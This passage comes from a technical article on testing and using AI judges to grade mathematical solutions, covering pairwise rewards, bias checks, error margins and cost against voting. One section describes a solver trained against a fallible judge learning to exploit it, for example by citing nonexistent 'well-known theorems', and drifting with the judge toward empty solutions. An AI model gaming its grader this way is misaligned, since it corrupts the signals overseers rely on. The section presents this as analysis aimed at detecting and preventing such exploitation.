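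Zhou and colleagues send only these groups to a judge, which compares solutions in pairs. To reduce the number of calls, one version compares each new solution with at most three earlier ones: the current best, the worst and the one in the middle. A group of eight then takes 1 + 2 + 5 × 3 = 18 calls, instead of the 28 needed to compare all pairs. A Bradley-Terry model converts the results into strengths, and the program rescales them so that the best solution in the group gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

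They trained Ministral 3 8B this way, with DeepSeekMath-V2 as the judge. The table gives the average percent accuracy on four sets of competition problems and the average number of judge calls per group.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 44.1 | 0 |
| Judge only, single solutions | 44.0 | 8.0 |
| Judge only, all pairs | 49.9 | 28.0 |
| Program, with single grading for uniform groups | 50.2 | 3.8 |
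| Program, with all pairs for uniform groups | 52.4 | 12.5 |
| Program, with three opponents for uniform groups | 52.7 | 7.7 |

Most of the gain over the program alone comes from using any judge at all for the uniform groups. Grading solutions one at a time in those groups adds about 6 points, and comparing them in pairs adds 2 more. The method also halved the number of solutions the solver had to write for each training step, because fewer were wasted.

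Because of the rescaling, the best solution in a group of eight wrong ones gets a reward of 1, the same as a right solution in another group, so training makes a wrong solution more likely. This can be useful if the solution's approach is sound, as with the quiz solution that looked for a pattern in small cases. It isn't useful if the judge preferred the solution only because its answer happened to be closer to the reference. In a group of eight right solutions, one has to come last, and training makes it less likely even if the judge ranked it last only for its style. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse because it turns the small differences in a group of near-ties into advantages of ordinary size.

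### What happens when a model is optimized against a fallible judge

Every judge passes some wrong solutions. The error rate from a test is a fair guide to how often this happens, as long as nobody selects or trains for those solutions. Optimization makes that rate less reliable because it favors whatever the judge passes, including wrong solutions.

Using verdicts to choose a solution favors solutions that fool the judge, but only mildly, because the choice is limited to what the solver already writes. A larger pool is more likely to contain such a solution. Chen and colleagues note that Cobbe and colleagues saw this in 2021, when searching through more solutions eventually did more harm than good.

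Training does this more strongly, because it changes what the solver writes. Suppose 2 percent of a solver's solutions cover a gap with the words "by a well-known theorem", and the judge passes 60 percent of those but only 50 percent of careful attempts. A test before training would barely detect the weakness, because such solutions are rare. But solutions with the phrase get more reward on average than careful ones, so training makes them more common. If they reach 90 percent of the total, most of the solutions the judge passes will rest on theorems that may not exist. The error rate measured before training will no longer apply, even though the judge hasn't changed.

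The reward rises whether the solver is getting better at math or only at getting high scores from the judge. Telling the two apart requires a measure that plays no part in the training, such as problems with known answers that the judge never scores, or solutions that a person regularly samples and reads. If the reward keeps rising while that measure stays flat or falls, the solver is learning to exploit the judge, and the training should stop until someone has found out how.

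Several of the methods above limit how much the judge's mistakes affect training. Zhou and colleagues keep the program's reward wherever it distinguishes between solutions and use the judge for less than half of the groups. Singh and colleagues train the judge on the solver's latest work, so its training data includes new habits as they appear, but their empty solutions show that the solver and judge can also drift together toward useless output. Proofs and open problems have no program to supply the reward, so the judge's mistakes enter it directly. Mahdavi and colleagues' seven accepted proofs, all of them wrong, show that a solver could learn to write wrong proofs even from a judge much stronger than itself.

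## Testing a judge before relying on it

A judge's published score may not hold for different problems, solvers or prompts. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tried three published prompts on six models that graded olympiad proofs. One prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3 percent, mainly because it led the model to reject correct proofs. A useful test therefore uses the exact prompt and the kind of solutions that the judge will see in practice.

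### Collecting problems and building pairs

The test problems need known answers and should be about as hard as the ones the judge will face. Recent problems are best, since the judge may have seen older ones in training. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three strong models solve 80 problems from olympiads held in 2024 or later, then paid experts to label every step of the solutions. A process reward model that scored 78.3 at finding the first error on the older ProcessBench scored 37.3 on this set. Weak judges failed because they marked nearly every step correct.

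The solutions should come from the solver that the judge will check, so that they contain the mistakes that solver makes. Planting errors in correct solutions takes less work, but the judge's scores then depend on who plants them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, had GPT-4o write flawed answers to questions in six fields, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers to 200 of the same questions. GPT-4o rated the two sets about equally subtle, but judges scored an average of 17.8 points lower on Claude's. For most kinds of error, the ranking of the judges hardly changed. Planted errors can therefore help to compare judges, but they don't show how often a judge will fail in use.

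A program can label the solutions by comparing their final answers with the answer key. Someone should also check the key, at least where the judge and the key disagree. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) dropped 6 of 198 GSM8K problems because the published answer was wrong or the problem didn't determine one.

The test needs four kinds of pair:

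| First solution | Second solution | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | A missed error, or a preference for the second position |
| Wrong | Right | A missed error, or a preference for the first position |
| Right | Right | Invented faults, or a habit of naming one winner |
| Wrong | Wrong | Reluctance to reject both |

A test with only right/wrong pairs would overrate a judge that assumes exactly one solution is right. A reasonable test set has one right/wrong pair from each of 400 problems, plus 100 pairs with two right solutions and 100 with two wrong ones. In some of the pairs with two wrong solutions, both should give the same answer, because solvers repeat their mistakes. If the judge will assess whether reasoning is valid, the set also needs solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. An expert has to label these, because answer matching can't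 find them.

It also helps to hold back some problems for a final test and set the passing standard in advance. Agrawal and colleagues chose their checker and decision rule on 60 GSM8K problems and their variants, then tested them once on the other 138. They had decided beforehand that the method must beat majority voting by at least 3 points.

### Running the judge

The judge should compare each pair in both orders, at least three times per order, with the settings planned for actual use. For 600 pairs, this takes at least 3,600 calls. If the verdicts agree within each order but differ between orders, the judge has a position bias. If they differ within one order, the cause is randomness, which a vote over several calls can reduce.

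Running a judge repeatedly with the two solutions in the same order would not reveal a bias toward one position. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on chat answers. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs, but Qwen chose one position about 69 percent of the time and Gemini about 62 percent.

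The records should also separate rejections from technical failures. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, studied a system that rewrites each solution as formal-looking steps before judges check it. In a diagnostic run, 52 of 88 completed problems failed at the rewriting stage and never reached a judge. Counting those as rejections would have made the judges seem much stricter than they were.

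### Accuracy and its margin of error

The simplest measure is accuracy on right/wrong pairs, averaged over the two orders. Suppose a judge picks the right solution in 83 of 100 pairs. The 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100) = 0.074

or about 7 points, so the judge's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 76 to 90 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

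The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but a judge tends to get pairs from the same problem right or wrong together. If the 100 pairs came from 20 problems and the judge always got all five pairs from a problem right or all five wrong, the test would contain only 20 independent results, and the margin would be 16 points. Repeated runs of the same pair also don't count as new pairs. To account for this, Gupta and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole problems, together with all their runs.

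When two judges or prompts are tested on the same pairs of solutions, the pairs on which they disagree are more informative than their accuracies. Agrawal and colleagues count fixes, where a new method corrects the old one's mistake, and breaks, where it gets wrong what the old one got right. A new method with 28 fixes and 50 breaks is meaningfully worse than the old one, even if its accuracy is only a couple of points lower.

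### Acceptance rates and how many solutions are right

Testing a judge that labels each solution also requires two separate rates, the share of right solutions it accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects. Their average is called balanced accuracy. Naik and colleagues call an accepted flawed proof a false negative, while Lu and colleagues call an accepted wrong solution a false positive, so plain descriptions such as "wrong solutions accepted" are safer.

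Neither rate shows how far to trust an acceptance, because that also depends on how many solutions are right to begin with. Suppose a judge accepts 95 percent of right solutions and 30 percent of wrong ones, and a fifth of the solutions are right. Out of 100 solutions:

- 20 are right, and the judge accepts 19 of them;
- 80 are wrong, and the judge accepts 24 of them.

When a fifth of the solutions are right, the judge accepts 43 solutions, of which only 19, or 44 percent, are right. That share would rise to 76 percent if half the solutions were right, and to 93 percent if four fifths were. A test set with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions would therefore make this judge look much more trustworthy than it is on hard problems. For 90 percent of the solutions it accepts to be right when only a fifth of all solutions are, the judge would have to accept fewer than 3 percent of the wrong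 ones.

Plain accuracy is misleading here too. The judge labels 75 of the 100 solutions correctly, while one that rejected everything would get 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they do now. For this judge it is 54 percent, which gives a kappa of 0.45, compared with 0 for the judge that rejects everything.

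When a user can tolerate losing only a few valid solutions, the best measure of a judge is how many invalid solutions it rejects within that limit. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports this measure for gpt-oss-120b with a limit of 5 percent. On the Hard2Verify set, a single verdict rejected 54.4 percent of the invalid solutions, and a vote over 16 verdicts rejected 69.2 percent. On a set of Putnam competition problems, the figures were 0 and 38.4 percent. The zero presumably means that a single verdict rejected too many valid solutions to meet the limit. With 16 verdicts, the user can choose how many must favor a solution before it passes.

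### Consistency without an answer key

Even on problems without known answers, a test can check whether a judge's verdicts contradict each other. Feng and colleagues define two measures of this. Intra-pair instability is the inconsistency between verdicts when the same two solutions are presented in different orders, which was reported earlier for their judges. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of verdicts on a question that would have to change for them all to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

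If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A in both presentation orders, its instability is zero, but no ranking fits its verdicts. Reversing its preference for C over A would make them fit one. That changes two verdicts, one for each order, so the violation score is 2.

Six answers to a question form 15 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders gives 30 verdicts. On the hard math questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average violation score was 3.66. If the answers have a true ranking, then on average at least 3.66 of the 30 verdicts, or 12 percent, were wrong. Pairs whose verdict changed with the order account for at least 2.9 of the 3.66, so swapping the order finds most of the contradictions, and comparing all six answers with one another adds little.

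These measures are cheap to compute. Feng and colleagues report that a full run of 19,500 verdicts costs under $7 with a low-priced model, though judges that reason at length would cost more. High inconsistency is a reason to reject a judge, but a consistent judge can still be inaccurate, so these measures alone don't justify accepting one.

Li and colleagues found that, on their full question set, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 80.9 percent of items, but the correct verdict in both orders for only 61.0 percent. It was therefore consistently wrong on about a fifth of them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between the two rates was 1.6 points. When an answer key exists, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders is a better measure than the share given the same verdict.

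Another way to test a judge that labels each solution correct or incorrect is to show it the same solution in different pairs. The label shouldn't depend on the other solution in the pair, so if the judge passes a solution in one pair and fails it in another, one of the labels is wrong.

### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

A judge can reach the correct verdict for a bad reason, such as rejecting the incorrect answer 126 in the hexagon problem because the solution "skips steps". To measure how often this happens, an evaluator can sample correct verdicts and count how many are based on a real error in the rejected solution.

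Li and colleagues used a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check the judges' reasons. They gave it the question, both answers, the type of planted error and the judge's reason. It accepted a reason only if that reason identified the specific error, so a general remark that one answer was more accurate didn't count. They used a hard subset of questions, each of which at least one of the seven judges had got wrong.

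| Judge | Correct verdicts with a correct reason (95% interval) | All items with both correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7 (75 to 100) | 73.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.7 (57 to 100) | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0 (25 to 100) | 20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4 (11 to 78) | – |

The last column multiplies the first figure by the judge's overall accuracy, which is 80.5 percent for Haiku. GPT-4o-mini's reasons look respectable, but its verdicts were seldom correct. The intervals are so wide that the order of the judges means little. A score of 44.4 percent is consistent with four good reasons out of nine. Only about a sixth of the full question set was mathematics, all of it from GSM8K.

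The second model needs testing too. Li and colleagues compared it with a person on 120 reasons, and the two agreed on 110. In the other ten, the model rejected a reason that the person found good, so it was too strict. However, the person could see the model's labels, which may have raised the agreement.

Two studies tested judges on harder mathematics. Naik and colleagues asked judges to name the faults in flawed olympiad proofs, then compared these with errors that GPT-5 Mini had marked using a correct proof. For two small models, about 85 percent of the faults they named matched. Some of the rest may be real errors that GPT-5 Mini didn't mark. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 89.7 percent at telling fully correct solutions from the others, but only 70.6 percent at finding the first error. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.7 and 52.5 percent.

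Reading the reasons behind 50 correct verdicts by hand is enough to spot a serious problem. If 85 percent of the reasons are good, the margin of error is about 10 points. Every wrong verdict is also worth reading, since the mistakes show what the prompt should address.

Requiring a judge to give evidence in a fixed form makes its reasons easier to check but may lower its accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues had a judge quote each given fact that a solution used and mark whether each condition held. On three sets of math problems, the same judge was 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points more accurate when it could reason freely. With the fixed form, it more often found no solution acceptable, and they couldn't establish why.

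### What published benchmarks can still show

Published benchmarks can rule out weak judges, but many no longer distinguish between the strongest ones. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the top seven judges on RewardBench were within about 3 points of each other in kappa. Scores were further apart on JudgeBench, whose 350 pairs have objectively correct labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 96.4 percent of the labels, Claude Opus 4.6 95.6 percent, GPT-5.4 81.2 percent and Qwen 3 8B 64.5 percent. The gap between the top two is about three pairs. Knowledge and reasoning questions make up 252 of the pairs, so at most 98 are mathematics.

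Judges have more room to improve at grading proofs. On the olympiad proofs that Naik and colleagues used, average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6 percent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also up to 25 percent less consistent over three runs, which accuracy alone doesn't show. None of these tests includes models as recent as GPT 6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, which may already score close to the maximum on some of the tests.

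Rankings also change from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench, which records preferences between chat answers, but twentieth on JudgeBench. GPT-5.4 ranked ninth on JudgeBench, but it gave more fully correct replies than any other unaided judge in the FaithSieve tests on proofs. Benchmarks are a good way to draw up a short list, but the final choice should depend on how well each judge does on one's own pairs.

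### Comparing with majority voting at equal cost

A judge that passes these tests may still be a poor use of computation, since the same budget could buy more candidate solutions and a larger vote. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measure the cost in units of one solution:

cost = S × (1 + λV)

Here S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. If each check is twice as long as a solution, generating eight solutions and checking each 32 times takes as much compute as generating 520 solutions without checks.

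With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH problems, a trained judge matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. But when its checks were counted, it needed eight times as much computation as voting to do so, and 128 times as much to gain 3.8 percent. This was a small, older model that judged solutions one at a time, so the ratios will differ for current judges.

A knockout tournament among eight solutions takes seven comparisons, or 14 judge calls if each pair is judged in both orders. If each call is as long as two solutions, the calls are equivalent to 28 more solutions, so the tournament should be compared with a vote over 36 solutions.

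Counting input tokens can make checking look much more compute-intensive. In the system that Gupta and colleagues tested, checking one problem took as many output tokens as generating 8 solutions, but as many total tokens as generating 19. They compared the system with voting on science questions from GPQA, and let both methods decline to answer when confidence was low. Each method answered 35 percent of the questions. The checking system got 87.6 percent of its answers right, and a vote over 8 solutions got 82.9 percent right. The difference of 4.8 percentage points has a 95 percent interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the test doesn't show which method is better.

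Judging works better when the judge is much stronger than the solver. Agrawal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b choose among the different answers that models with 4 to 12 billion parameters gave in four attempts. Accuracy rose from 88.5 percent with voting to 94.1 percent on problems based on GSM8K, and from 56.4 to 66.0 percent on problems based on MATH-500. When the solvers checked their own attempts with the fixed-form prompt, accuracy fell by 3.3 points on the GSM8K-based problems and 2.3 points on the MATH-500-based ones.

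Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't compare against a vote over eight attempts or against gpt-oss-120b solving the problems itself. The second might beat every method of choosing among the weaker models' answers. Anyone with a strong judge and a weak solver should run both comparisons.

They also give a rule for when a verdict should override the vote. In their GSM8K development data, an answer with three of four votes was right 77.8 percent of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 9.7 percent of the time. To overturn a 3–1 vote, the judge must be about 32 times as likely to accept a right solution as a wrong one. The judge in the earlier example, which accepts 95 percent of right solutions and 30 percent of wrong ones, is only 3.2 times as likely, so it can break a 2–2 tie but shouldn't overrule a clear majority.

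### When another kind of check is better

Exact answer matching is the first choice when a problem has a known short answer. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can't assess reasoning and may reject a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. A judge with the reference answer is more flexible but more lenient. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 127 of 997 responses that a strict matching program had rejected, and rejected only one that the program had accepted. Some of the 127 were probably correct answers that the program couldn't parse. But in eight of nine disputed cases without a boxed answer, the judge had accepted a response that stopped before reaching any answer. It is sensible to run the program first and send the judge only the rejected responses that contain a final answer.

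Code works well for calculations, finite counts and substitution. It can't prove a claim about infinitely many cases by testing examples, and if the person who wrote the code misread the problem, the code repeats the mistake. Gupta and colleagues note that computer algebra can check the computations in an argument but doesn't guarantee that the whole argument is correct.

**A proof checker such as Lean** is much more reliable than any judge at verifying that a formal proof establishes its formal statement. A person or a model still has to translate the solution into a formal proof and, as with FaithSieve, check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Naik and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that automatic translation still struggled with the range and ambiguity of ordinary proofs, and a failed translation doesn't show that a proof is wrong.

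A human expert can assess an unusual method, notice that a problem is faulty, and decide whether a gap matters, but experts can't do this at the scale of best-of-N or training. Labeling and reviewing the 200 solutions in *Hard2Verify* took over 500 hours, more than two and a half hours each. People also disagree. When Feng and colleagues showed the same pair to different graduate students in opposite orders, the verdicts conflicted on 33.2 percent of the hard pairs, which covered several subjects. Expert time is most useful for labeling the test set, judging pairs where the judge's verdict changes with the order, and checking any proof that other work will depend on.
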